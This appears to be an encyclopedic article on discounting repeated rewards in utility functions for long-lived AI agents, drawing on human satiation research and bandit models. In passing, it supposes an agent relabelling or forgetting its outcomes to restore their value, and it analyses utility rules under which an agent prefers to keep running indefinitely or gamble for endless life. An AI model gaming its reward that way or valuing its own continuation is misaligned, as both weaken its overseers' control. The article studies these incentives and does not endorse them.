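# Discounting repeated rewards: novelty and diminishing returns in utility functions for long-lived AI agents

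## What it means for a repeated outcome to lose value

A repetition discount makes an outcome add less utility the more often it, or something similar, has already occurred. The idea comes from the way people tire of repeated songs, meals and jokes. It matters most for an agent that could live very long, such as an AI system that runs for centuries. Some writers hold that such an agent's goals should include a repetition discount, because without one it might find the single best thing and do it forever. Others reply that boredom helps people learn and is no guide to what is worth having. A third group, concerned more with safety than with the good life, wants repeats to count for less so that an AI system has little to gain from producing enormous amounts of one thing.

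### Agents, rewards and utility functions

An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on their outcomes, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A utility function describes an agent's preferences by giving every outcome a number. The agent takes the action whose outcome has the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, it takes the action with the highest average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

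Utility is only a measure of how strongly an agent pursues an outcome. The entry *utility function* on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, explains that an agent does not pursue chocolate ice cream in order to get some further thing called utility. There are therefore no diminishing returns on utility itself, though an agent can assign less utility to the tenth song than to the first.

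Much of the research on artificial agents works with rewards. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the program receives a number after each step and learns to act so that these numbers add up to as much as possible. If the total plays the part of utility, then utility is additive, the plain sum of the values of separate outcomes:

U = u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … + u(x_T)

Here x₁ is the outcome in period 1, x_T is the outcome in the last period, and u is the same function in every period. An outcome therefore adds the same amount to the sum whether or not it has happened before.

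Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers typically treat rewards as additive and as independent of the states an agent has visited before. Researchers make this assumption largely because it is convenient. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) notes that additive rewards simplify the search for a good plan, because a program can split a long plan into the next step and the value of the state it leads to. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that nobody has established that the standard sum suits general use, for example as a model of human preferences.

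Economists have a similar sum, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (2002) lists its assumptions, including "consumption independence", which is the same as additive utility's indifference to repeats. Under this assumption, a person's preference between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight does not depend on whether she ate Italian last night. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who wrote the paper, see no compelling reason to believe this. Nor did Samuelson, who remarked in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday could be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today.

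Rationality does not require additive utility. Expected utility theory requires an agent's preferences over complete outcomes to be consistent, and a complete outcome can be a whole life of listening to music. An agent can consistently rank a life of varied songs above a life with the best song on repeat.

### Three songs and ten periods

Suppose an agent plays one song in each of ten periods and has three songs to choose from. On a first hearing, the songs are worth 10, 9 and 8. With additive utility, the best song is worth 10 in every period, so the agent plays it ten times and gets a total utility of 100.

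If each repeat of a song is worth half the previous play of that song, ten plays of the best song bring 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, for a total of 19.98. The agent can do much better by always choosing the song with the highest marginal value, which is the value one more play adds given the plays so far. After one play of the best song, a second would add only 5, while the two unheard songs would add 9 and 8, so the agent plays those next. Another round of all three adds 5, 4.5 and 4, and a third adds 2.5, 2.25 and 2. The last period goes to a fourth play of the best song, which adds 1.25. The total is 48.5, the highest possible, because these are the ten most valuable plays available.

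The agent's utility function is the same in every period, but the history it takes as input changes. Frederick and colleagues make the same distinction when they treat the effects of habit as a dependence between periods rather than a change in the utility function.

Halving is a steep discount, and it makes the arithmetic easy. *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards* (Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues), which presents learning programs for rewards of this kind, multiplies the reward by a fixed factor each time the agent returns to the same place. A factor of 0.5 gives the song example, and a factor of 1 gives additive utility. The example leaves out recovery, the return of value after a break. Under the halving rule, a song regains no value after a year's rest, and the order of the ten plays doesn't affect the total.

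### Time discounting and diminishing returns

Time discounting means valuing an outcome less because it comes later, whether or not it is a repeat. Suppose the agent values each period half as much as the one before and does not discount repeats. Ten plays of the best song are again worth 19.98, but the agent now has no reason to play anything else, because delay reduces the value of all three songs by the same proportion. The mixed schedule in the table has four plays of the best song and three of each of the others.

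| Schedule | Additive utility | Each repeat worth half the previous play | Each period worth half the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best song ten times | 100 | 19.98 | 19.98 |
| Mixed schedule | 91 | 48.5 | 19.84 at most |

The two discounts also treat novelty differently. If the agent first hears the second-best song in period ten, the song keeps its full value of 9 under the repetition discount but falls to less than 0.02 under the time discount.

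Reinforcement learning programs commonly have a time discount, partly because it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run has no end. This discount lowers a reward's value for coming later, not for being repeated, so a program that has it will repeat its highest-valued action as readily as one without it. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" more broadly, for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including changing tastes, and reserve "time preference" for preferring utility sooner.

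Diminishing returns to money or goods are closer to a repetition discount, and writers often call both diminishing marginal utility. Moskovitz and colleagues illustrate the term with ice cream and money. A second cone rarely tastes as good as the first, and the step from nothing to $10 seems bigger than the step from $1,000 to $1,010. The money example goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that the richer a person is, the less each extra coin is worth to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Paying 9,000 ducats for it can be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper.

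In Bernoulli's case, the value of another ducat depends on how much a person has at the moment of choice. A rich man who loses his fortune values the next ducat as much as any pauper does. A repetition discount depends on history, and a listener cannot undo having heard a piece of music. An agent can have one kind of diminishing return without the other. For example, when economists sum utility over days, each extra portion of food in a day usually adds less than the last, but the count restarts the next day. That gives the agent a reason to spread its food over the week but none to vary the menu.

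### Pleasure, choice and value

The falling numbers in the example could measure the listener's pleasure while the song plays, the listener's willingness to choose it again, or how good it is that the song is played. Philosophers and economists have used the word "utility" for all three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jeremy Bentham and the other classic utilitarians meant pleasure or happiness by it, decision theorists now typically mean preference, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to measure what is objectively better.

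A person's choices can fail to reflect the pleasure or pain that outcomes bring, even without repetition. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the two. Judged by his choices, the toasters have equal utility, but his gasp when he uses the faulty one suggests that it gives him a worse experience.

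Repetition can lead people to choose something less, or more, than their enjoyment of it would justify. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switch from a favourite to things they enjoy less than they would have enjoyed repeating the favourite. Some of those people were choosing songs, and Brown and Feinberg (2004), in *How Variety Alters Experience*, point out that they had not tired of their top-ranked ones. Addiction can show the opposite pattern. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that in vulnerable people repeated drug use increases wanting while liking stays level or declines. Pleasure and choice diverge in such cases, so they cannot both be sure signs of value.

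A repeated outcome can also keep its value while the pleasure it brings and the desire for it both fall. A nurse who gives her thousandth vaccination may feel nothing and may want a different job, but the thousandth child is as well protected as the first.

Songs are a harder case than vaccinations, because much of the good of a song seems to lie in the enjoyment. Kahneman and colleagues show that, given a few conditions, the total pleasure of an experience depends only on how long a person spends at each level of pleasure, so an equally pleasant hour counts the same whenever it comes. But they do not think activities add up this way. Whether a hard walk or a book is the better choice for the afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer, and the measure of pleasure has to reflect that difference.

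An agent with additive utility over pleasure can still vary its songs without a repetition discount, because if the tenth play of a song gives a tenth of the enjoyment of the first, it adds a tenth as much utility. A repetition discount on value is a stronger claim, that the tenth play adds less even if the listener enjoys it exactly as much as the first. People may rarely enjoy a tenth play that much, but the builders of an artificial agent might be able to design it so that its enjoyment never fades, if it can feel enjoyment at all.

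The dispute is over whether enjoying a thing less, or being less willing to choose it again, shows that the thing has lost value. Kahneman and colleagues do not try to settle this. They limit their analysis to situations in which a separate value judgment has already made pleasure a relevant standard. Drawing conclusions from the psychology of boredom about what a long-lived agent should pursue likewise requires a separate argument that boredom reliably indicates a loss of value.

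### Why the length of a life matters

Over ten periods, a discount on repeated outcomes can be too small to change an agent's choices. If each repeat of a song is worth a millionth less than the previous play, the agent still plays the best song ten times, as an additive agent does. Its total is less than a thousandth of a point below the additive agent's 100. A designer could not tell the two agents apart from their first ten choices.

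If both agents live for a billion periods, they have time for about 5,700 years of three-minute songs. The additive agent plays one song a billion times and collects 10 billion. The other agent makes the same first ten choices and stays with the best song for about 105,000 plays, or seven months of continuous listening, before the second song becomes worth playing. After roughly 20 million periods, 2 percent of its life, another play of any of the three songs is worth only a thousandth of what the best one was worth at first. For the remaining 98 percent, almost any new song, however poor, is worth more than replaying the old ones, and if the agent never finds one, its total cannot exceed 27 million.

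AI agents do not yet operate on anything like this scale. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "long-lived" for agents that act on and off over days to months in a changing world, and tests them on tasks that span simulated weeks. A steep discount would do damage even over weeks. One task is a daily digest, and under the halving rule the digest on day twenty would be worth about a five-hundred-thousandth of the first, so the agent would have almost no reason to write it.

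*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists requirements for future agents, including operating over very long periods, "potentially indefinitely", and keeping their objectives stable while they accumulate experience that might bias them. An agent with a repetition discount could technically meet the stability requirement, since its utility function never changes, and still behave after a century in ways that nobody had seen before. Its designers would have to choose the discount rate, which could be zero, long before they could observe the effects of that choice.

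## What studies of people show about repeated pleasures

Arguments for a repetition discount usually start from human psychology, where two separate findings are relevant. In hedonic adaptation, a person's felt happiness returns towards its earlier level after a lasting change, such as a pay rise or an injury. In satiation, a person enjoys one thing less as they have it repeatedly. Psychologists use these terms loosely. O'Brien (2026), in *Bored?*, applies "hedonic adaptation" to the fading fun of a repeated game or video, and Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, call the same effect "hedonic decline". The distinction matters here because a person can adapt to something that happened only once, without any repetition.

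### Adaptation to lasting changes

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared the pursuit of happiness to a treadmill. On their account, people judge their circumstances against what they are used to. They soon get used to each improvement, so they have to keep finding better things to stay as happy as they were.

Brickman tested the idea with Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman in a study published in 1978. They interviewed 22 Illinois state lottery winners with prizes from $50,000 to $1 million, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls who lived near the winners. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5, and how much they enjoyed everyday activities such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

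| Group | Present happiness | Pleasure in everyday activities |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners (22) | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Controls (22) | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims (29) | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The lottery winners were not reliably happier than the controls, and they took less pleasure in ordinary things. The paralysed accident victims scored 0.86 points below the controls on happiness, although people often retell the study as proof that paralysed people end up as happy as everyone else. With only 22 winners, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of winning. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, within about a year and a half of the event, so they had no measure of how happy anyone had been before or became later.

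In panel studies, researchers question the same people year after year, so they can observe adaptation directly. The results only partly support the hedonic treadmill. In 2004, Richard Lucas and colleagues reported on a German panel of more than 24,000 people followed over 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with life and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level even after finding new work. In 2007, Lucas reported on 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who had become disabled. Their happiness fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop relative to the usual spread of scores, and recovered little over the following years.

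Lyubomirsky (2011) reviews evidence that people adapt to favourable and unfavourable changes at different rates.

The best evidence on lottery winners now comes from *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020), which surveyed a large sample of Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a major lottery event and compared winners of large prizes with matched controls. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference lasted for over a decade with no sign of shrinking. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. This may partly explain the conflict with the 1978 study, which asked about happiness rather than satisfaction with life as a whole.

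Even if people adapted completely, this would be weak evidence for a repetition discount. A lottery winner wins once and then lives in the same improved circumstances for years, which is different from receiving the same reward repeatedly. The treadmill idea also concerns how happy people are each year, not how much each year's happiness should count. If someone's happiness returns to 7 out of 10 after every change for fifty years, additive utility still counts each year at 7 in full.

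People adapt to bad things as well. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, reviewed research on noise, imprisonment, bereavement and disability alongside research on wealth and other pleasant changes. Few people would take a prisoner's fading reaction as proof that the tenth year in a cell is a smaller loss than the first, or that release does less good the longer the sentence has lasted. They would say that the prisoner has got used to something that is still bad. In the same way, a lottery winner's money may still be good for the winner after the 

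excitement has faded.

Sheldon, Boehm and Lyubomirsky (2012) review experiments on whether variety helps people keep a gain in happiness, and argue that people who vary their activities and circumstances can stay near the top of their usual range of happiness. On this view, part of what looks like adaptation to a new house or a marriage is satiation with the things people repeatedly do in it.

### How enjoyment falls with repetition

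Satiation is much closer to what a repetition discount describes. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, concludes that nearly everyone satiates on nearly every experience given enough of it. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, describe an experiment by Ratner and colleagues in which people listened to a 45-second sample of a favourite song fifteen times in quick succession. They enjoyed it at first, but decidedly less after the sixth play.

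Redden thinks a full stomach, the usual explanation for tiring of food, accounts for surprisingly little of it. People can like a food less within a couple of minutes of eating it, long before they have digested anything. A new dish can restore salivation in someone who has just had a large meal, which is why people who are "full" still want dessert. People also tire of art, smells and social occasions, which do not fill the stomach.

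Redden proposes that three processes together make a repeated pleasure less enjoyable. First, as a thirsty person drinks lemonade, their need for liquid shrinks. Second, their sense of taste adjusts, so the drink seems less sweet, and their attention drifts to the rest of the room. Third, people reflect on what they have had. A week after eating a dish at a restaurant, a person has long since digested it, but the thought of having had it recently can still make it less appealing. These processes run on different timescales, from seconds to weeks, so a single rate of decline can only approximate them.

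People also differ a good deal in how quickly they tire of a repeated pleasure. Redden writes that he could probably eat sushi every day, while his wife would shudder at such a diet. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes three patterns among individuals: enjoyment stays flat, declines steadily, or drops quickly near the start. Averaging over such a group can produce a smooth downward curve that fits hardly anyone in it. A designer who bases the shape of a discount on that average may miss that some people show no decline at all.

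The purpose of an activity can also affect how quickly its pleasure fades. O'Brien describes an experiment in which people received $25 and spent $5 a day for five days. Some bought themselves the same small treat every day, such as a coffee, while others spent the money on someone else in the same way each time, such as by putting it in a café's tip jar. Happiness declined more slowly among the givers. In a follow-up, people played the same game repeatedly, and those whose winnings went to a charity of their choice tired of it more slowly than those who kept the money.

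These experiments support the simplest feature of a repetition discount, which is that rewards count for less the more they are repeated. But they measure only enjoyment, so they cannot show whether a repeat is worth less when people enjoy it as much as the first time.

### Recovery after a break

Satiation usually wears off. Leonard Epstein and colleagues gave 32 women a meal of macaroni and cheese five times, either on consecutive days or once a week. The women who ate it daily tired of it faster and ate less. Those who ate it weekly showed no satiation over the five weeks, as Redden notes, so a week was apparently long enough for them to recover fully.

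Much shorter breaks can help. Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein asked 106 people to choose their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some then heard their top choice nine times and others heard a random mix of all three. In both groups, the songs played either back to back or with a minute between them. Without breaks, people preferred the mix, and enjoyment of the single song fell substantially over the nine plays. With breaks, the fall was too small to be statistically significant, and people preferred hearing only their favourite. Averaged over both playlists, though, people enjoyed the session more without breaks.

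Breaks helped less in other studies. Galak and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which people ate pasta with a curried meat sauce only once a week for ten weeks and still grew considerably tired of it. In another experiment, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times, and three weeks later their enjoyment had hardly recovered. A short pause may prevent satiation more easily than a long one reverses it.

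Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), in *Variety Amnesia*, found that people who have tired of something enjoy it again if they recall the variety of other things they have had since, but that they seldom do this unprompted. Participants heard the chorus of a song 20 times and returned three weeks later. Those who listed other musicians they had heard in the meantime enjoyed the song as much as ever, while those who did not showed little recovery. Both groups had the same break, so the time since the last play cannot explain the difference.

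Four laboratory studies in *Lack of Autonomy and Spontaneous Recovery from Hedonic Decline* (Si, Hu and Dai, 2025) suggest that after repetition reduces people's enjoyment, it also recovers more slowly when they have less control over what they consume.

A discount modelled on people would therefore need a recovery term, which the halving rule for the three songs lacks. The experiments do not give a single recovery rate, since full recovery took a week or less for one dish, while a song had barely recovered after three weeks.

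### Similarity and the sense of repetition

People tire most of what they have just had, and to a lesser degree of similar things. Food scientists test this by having people taste and rate several foods, eat as much as they like of one, and then rate them all again. Liking falls much more for the eaten food than for the others, but it also falls for foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell. In one study that Redden reviews, people ate over 40 percent more when a four-course meal had a different food in each course than when every course was the same. Even trivial differences matter, as people tire of the colour of M&M's they have been eating although all the colours taste the same.

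Epstein, Fletcher and colleagues (2013), in *Food characteristics, long-term habituation and energy intake*, tested whether similar meals count as repeats over several days. They gave 31 overweight children a daily laboratory meal. On the first and fifth days, all the children ate the same macaroni and cheese. On the days between, one group ate it again, another ate different versions of it, and a third ate a variety of dishes. On the fifth day, the first two groups ate less of it than on the first day, while the third group ate more. The different versions were evidently similar enough to count as repeats.

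How people classify a repeated pleasure can affect how quickly they tire of it. In *Reducing Satiation* (Redden, 2008), 135 people each ate 22 jelly beans while a screen described every bean. Some saw a general label, such as "jelly bean", and others saw the flavour, such as cherry or orange. Everyone ate the same assortment, but enjoyment declined more slowly among those who saw the flavours. Redden also found that people tired of nature photographs more slowly under specific headings such as "bird" or "beach" than under general ones such as "animal" or "nature".

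*When promoting similarity slows satiation*, which reports five studies with music, art and food, found cases in which drawing people's attention to the similarity among stimuli slowed their satiation. Looking for what the stimuli have in common can lead people to group them into a single category and then notice the variety within it. A rule that discounts an outcome in proportion to its similarity to earlier ones would get these cases wrong.

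Satiation also depends partly on how many repeats people think they have had. Joseph Redden and Jeff Galak showed people a beach photograph for five minutes, then asked how often they had seen it, using a scale designed to make some of them feel they had seen it a lot. Those people enjoyed the photograph less the next time, although everyone had seen it equally often. In another experiment, people who imagined eating a cube of cheese 30 times were more satiated on cheese afterwards than people who imagined moving a cube, though neither group had eaten any. Failures of memory reduce satiation. Redden cites research that found this effect with amnesia, and people who eat lunch in front of the television eat more at a later meal.

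Changing how people consume something familiar can also make it feel new. O'Brien had people eat popcorn one kernel at a time, either by hand or with chopsticks. In the first round, the chopstick users enjoyed the popcorn more. By the second round, the method was no longer novel and the difference in enjoyment had disappeared.

This evidence supports a discount based on similarity, but in people the discount depends on the similarity they notice. One person may count a cherry jelly bean as a repeat while another, eating from the same bowl, counts it as new. An artificial agent that counted repeats as people do would have a motive to relabel or forget its outcomes, because either would restore their value without changing anything else.

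### When repetition raises enjoyment

A utility function that always values a reward less each time it is repeated would misdescribe many ordinary pleasures. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people come to like unfamiliar words, symbols and faces more just by seeing them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Can the Palatability of Healthy, Satiety-Promoting Foods Increase with Repeated Exposure* cites several studies in which people similarly became more accepting of less palatable or low-fat foods as they kept eating them.

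In a study published in 1992, Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell found that repetition lowered people's liking for a song they had liked and raised it for a yogurt they had at first disliked. Galak and colleagues note that psychologists have long debated when liking will rise and when it will fall. Initial familiarity and liking seem to matter, since many of the clearest gains are for things that people did not know or did not much like at first.

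People keep enjoying some favourite songs for a very long time. In 2013, Frederick Conrad, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and colleagues surveyed 204 people about the song they were listening to most. About 86 percent played it daily or a few times a week, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why you never get sick of listening to your favourite song* (2018). Conrad suggests that listeners can form a personal relationship with a song that keeps them fond of it through very many plays. The survey shows that some songs stay enjoyable despite heavy repetition, but not how many do, because it asked only about current favourites and so left out songs that people had already grown sick of.

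Repetition can also increase pleasure by building skill. A beginner at the piano gets little pleasure from a piece they can barely play, and may enjoy it far more after a hundred attempts. People absorbed in a task that matches their abilities often report a state psychologists call flow, and *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) points out that familiar tasks do not bore people when they produce flow. An agent whose discount started with the second attempt might give up an instrument just before it became rewarding. The discount would need either to let the reward rise before it falls or to treat a piece played well as a different outcome from the same piece played badly.

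### People's predictions about repeats

People often enjoy repeated experiences more than they expect to. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) tested this in seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first study, visitors leaving a genetics exhibit at a Chicago museum rated their visit from 1 to 7. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy going round again at once, and others actually went round again. Those who predicted expected the second visit to be duller, but those who went again enjoyed it as much as their first visit. O'Brien repeated the comparison with a film and a video game. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where O'Brien works, enjoyment declined somewhat in some cases, but always by less than people had predicted.

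The mistake can cost people money. In another of the studies, participants watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and then chose between seeing it again and touring a new city. Ninety-two percent chose the new city, and most were willing to give up part of their payment to avoid the repeat, 12 percent of it on average. O'Brien's explanation is that people who imagine a second visit replay what they remember, whereas people who make one notice things they had missed. If so, the second visit was partly a new experience, and the results are weaker evidence that people enjoy exact repeats.

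People also misjudge how the interval between pleasures affects their desire for variety. In an experiment by Galak and colleagues, 70 students filled a ten-slot playlist from nine pieces of classical music, either all in advance or one piece at a time. When the pieces played back to back, both groups wanted about the same amount of variety. With two-minute gaps between pieces, the students who planned ahead chose more variety than the others and enjoyed their music less. Another experiment, with 138 students and a slideshow of beach photographs, gave a similar result. The planners chose the same variety whether the photographs appeared back to back or 90 seconds apart, while those who chose as they went wanted less variety as the gaps grew.

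Memory can reinforce the error. The people Ratner and colleagues studied enjoyed the repeats more but remembered the varied sequence as better. Someone who planned their next playlist from memory would make the same mistake again.

Redden also cites evidence of the opposite error, that people underestimate how quickly they will tire of a product once they own it. Both errors are a reason for caution about thought experiments on very long lives. Someone who imagines hearing one song for a century and finds the idea unbearable is making the kind of forecast that people made badly about a museum exhibit. But the experiments do not show that the century would be pleasant, because O'Brien tested only one repeat in the museum, and none of these studies of music and food involved more than a few dozen exposures.

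### What boredom responds to

Repetition is only one cause of boredom, the feeling that most obviously suggests an activity has lost its value. Danckert and Elpidorou review several explanations of boredom. The first treats it as a demand for novelty that arises as the current experience loses its emotional intensity. Supporting this, people bored by a stream of pleasant stimuli tend to turn to unpleasant ones, and vice versa. But regular family meals can stay meaningful, and a lecture in a foreign language can be boring even if it is entirely new.

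Another explanation is that boredom tracks opportunity cost, meaning what a person gives up by continuing the present activity. Researchers tested this by leaving people alone with their thoughts, either in an empty room or in one with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, that they were not allowed to touch. People were more bored in the room with the puzzle. They were doing the same thing for the same length of time, so the difference came from the alternatives in view. A repetition discount, by contrast, lowers the value of a repeated outcome regardless of what else is available.

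Danckert and Elpidorou propose that people get bored when a task engages their minds too little or too much for their abilities and wishes. On this account, a routine task becomes boring because it no longer occupies the person's mind. The same task might occupy someone else, or the same person when they are tired.

A feeling can usefully steer behaviour without measuring value accurately. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, found that simulated agents that get used to their rewards learn faster, even though they are less happy. Boredom can lead people to choose things that are plainly worse. Participants in one study felt an electric shock and said they would pay to avoid another. The researchers then left them in an empty room with nothing to do, and many chose to shock themselves.

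## Ways to write a repetition discount into a utility function

People enjoy a thing less as they repeat it, enjoy it more again after a break, and also tire somewhat of similar things. A utility function can include any of these effects without the others. The simplest formulas only count how often an outcome has occurred. Others let its value recover after a break, and the most general let one outcome lower the value of similar ones. Formulas that give similar totals over ten periods can give very different totals over a billion.

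### Discounts by count

Suppose the k-th occurrence of an outcome is worth

u × g(k)

where u is its value the first time and g is a rule that starts at 1 and falls as k grows. The halving rule for the three songs was g(k) = 0.5^(k−1). A gentler rule, g(k) = 0.9^(k−1), takes a tenth off the value with each repeat, so an outcome worth 10 brings 10, then 9, then 8.1, and so on. After n occurrences the total is

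100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

which gets ever closer to 100 without reaching it. Ten occurrences bring 65.1 and fifty bring 99.5.

With g(k) = 1/k, the second occurrence is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and the hundredth a hundredth as much. The total is only 29.3 after ten occurrences, but it grows without limit. It reaches about 75 after 1,000 occurrences, passes 100 at the 12,367th, and reaches 213 after a billion. The 1/k rule looks harsher than the other rule if they are compared only over the first ten thousand occurrences.

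A ceiling limits how much an agent can gain by living on. Under the 0.9 rule, an agent that has had its only outcome fifty times can gain at most 0.52 more, even if it lives forever. If staying switched on lowers its utility by 0.01 per period, it does best to stop after 66 periods, because the next occurrence would add less than 0.01. Under the 1/k rule, the same agent does best to stop after about 1,000 periods. Removing the ceiling therefore only delays the stopping point, because the value of each further repeat still falls towards zero.

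The ceiling matters more when the agent can gamble with the length of its life. Suppose it can have 50 periods for certain, or a 99 percent chance of endless life and a 1 percent chance of no life at all. Under the 0.9 rule it takes the 50 periods, which are worth 99.5 against 99 for the gamble. Under the 1/k rule endless life has infinite value, so the agent would take even a one-in-a-million chance of it over any finite life. The rules can lead to different choices even with finite lives. If the agent must choose between a certain 1,000 periods and an even chance of ten million or none, it gambles under the 1/k rule, because the gamble is worth 83.5 and the certain life 74.9. Under the 0.9 rule it takes the 1,000 periods, which are worth 100 against 50 for the gamble.

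New types of outcome raise the cap on total utility. With songs worth 10, 9 and 8, the 0.9 rule caps the total at 270, and each new song adds ten times its first-play value to the cap. If the agent can always find another song worth at least 1, there is no cap. An agent with this kind of discount wants a long life mainly for outcomes it has not yet had.

A designer might try to keep old outcomes worthwhile by adding a floor, so that no repeat is ever worth less than a tenth of the first occurrence. With this floor, the agent plays its three songs 63 times, until no discounted play is worth more than 1. After that, the best song is worth 1 per play and the others are worth less, so the agent plays the best song forever. The floor removes the ceiling on total utility, but it also brings back the endless repetition of one song that the discount was supposed to prevent.

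Computer scientists study count discounts as a kind of bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. In a "rotting" bandit, rewards can fall but never rise. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes rewards that fall each time an arm is chosen from rewards that fall with time. Only the first kind of fall is a repetition discount. For example, listeners get bored when a service keeps recommending songs of one genre, while news goes out of date whether or not anyone reads it.

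If every arm loses value only through use, and the agent knows how fast, it maximizes its total by taking the largest reward available in each period, as the agent with three songs did. This greedy method fails when one option wears out with use and another with time. Suppose an agent with ten periods has a record worth 10 per play for five plays and nothing afterwards, and a radio programme worth 5 per period that goes off the air after period five. If it always takes the larger reward, it uses up the record just as the programme ends, and its total is 50. If it listens to the radio first, it gets 75. Seznec and colleagues prove that in such mixed cases the greedy method can lose a quarter of the highest conceivable total, and that any learning program can lose at least an eighth. In this example the greedy agent loses 25 out of a conceivable 100, which is 10 in every period.

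When the cases are not mixed, falling rewards make learning easier because, apart from noise, an arm's past average is never lower than its next reward. For each arm, Seznec and colleagues' program averages the last reward, the last two, the last three and so on, adds a margin for noise to each average, and keeps the lowest figure. It then pulls the arm with the highest figure. The program comes close to the best achievable result without being told whether rewards fall with use or with time. Rewards that rise with practice, like a beginner's at the piano, are much harder to learn about, even without noise.

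### Discounts with recovery

To let value return after a break, the formula can replace the count with a stock that builds up with use and drains away over time. Suppose each enjoyment adds 1 to the stock, the stock halves every period, and an outcome with base value u pays

u / (1 + stock)

The stock is 0 before the first play of the song worth 10, so that play yields the full 10. The stock then rises to 1 and halves to 0.5, so an immediate repeat yields 10/1.5, or 6.67. The next two repeats yield 5.71 and 5.33. If the agent keeps going, the stock before each play approaches 1, because adding 1 to a stock of 1 and halving the result gives 1 again, and the yield approaches 5.

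Now suppose the agent rotates three songs with base values of 10, 9 and 8. Each song's stock halves three times between plays and settles at 1/7, so each play yields seven eighths of the song's base value. The songs yield 8.75, 7.875 and 7, an average of 7.875 a period. The agent loses some base value by playing the weaker songs, but gains more by letting each song's stock decay between plays.

The next table gives the total from a single outcome worth 10 that the agent repeats in every period.

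| Periods | No discount | g(k) = 0.9^(k−1) | g(k) = 1/k | Stock that halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 65.1 | 29.3 | 58.0 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 74.9 | 5,008 |
| 1 million | 10 million | 100 | 143.9 | 5 million |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 | 213.0 | 5 billion |

After ten periods, the recovery rule and the 0.9 rule give similar totals. After a billion, the agent under the recovery rule has collected half as much as an agent with no discount, and it still gains 5 from every further period. This is more than the 0.01 it loses by running, so it would keep running indefinitely. A recovery discount therefore gives an agent a reason to vary what it does and still leaves it a reason to continue.

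The speed of recovery determines how much variety the agent needs. In the long run, an outcome repeated every n periods is worth 1 − γⁿ of its base value, where γ is the share of the stock that remains after one period. With γ = 0.5, each song in a rotation of three is worth seven eighths of its base value. If the stock takes ten periods to halve, a rotation of three gives less than a fifth, and the agent needs thirty songs to get back to seven eighths. Human recovery rates vary so much that a designer who copies them could get very different agents depending on which experiment the rate came from.

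*Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (2026) uses a simpler rule, in which an option's reward depends only on the gap since its last use. After a gap of d periods the reward is 1 − (1 − μ)^d, where μ is the option's recharging rate. With μ = 0.5, an option gives 0.5 if it is used every period and 0.875 if it is used every third period, the same fractions that the stock produces in the long run. The order of choices matters under such rules. Strict rotation among three of these options averages 0.875, while picking among them at random averages 0.75 because the agent sometimes repeats an option too soon.

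### Satiation in economics and "rebounding" bandits

Economists have built satiation into the sum that Samuelson proposed. In the model of Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, a person who already has a satiation level y and consumes an amount x gains

v(y + x) − v(y)

where v is a curve that flattens as it rises. The satiation level then becomes γ(y + x). If v is the square root and γ is 0.5, the first unit adds 1. A unit in every period adds 0.41 in the long run, and a unit in every third period adds 0.69.

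The formula also removes an oddity of the standard sum. Two slices of cake eaten together should be worth about as much as two slices eaten a few seconds apart. But if an agent applies the square root to each period separately, two slices in one period are worth 1.41 and two in separate periods are worth 2, however short the periods are. The agent could raise its utility just by splitting its meals across more and shorter periods. In Baucells and Sarin's model, this advantage disappears as the interval between slices shrinks, because satiation has no time to fade. *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, their earlier paper, notes that the model matches the standard one when the intervals are long enough that no satiation carries over.

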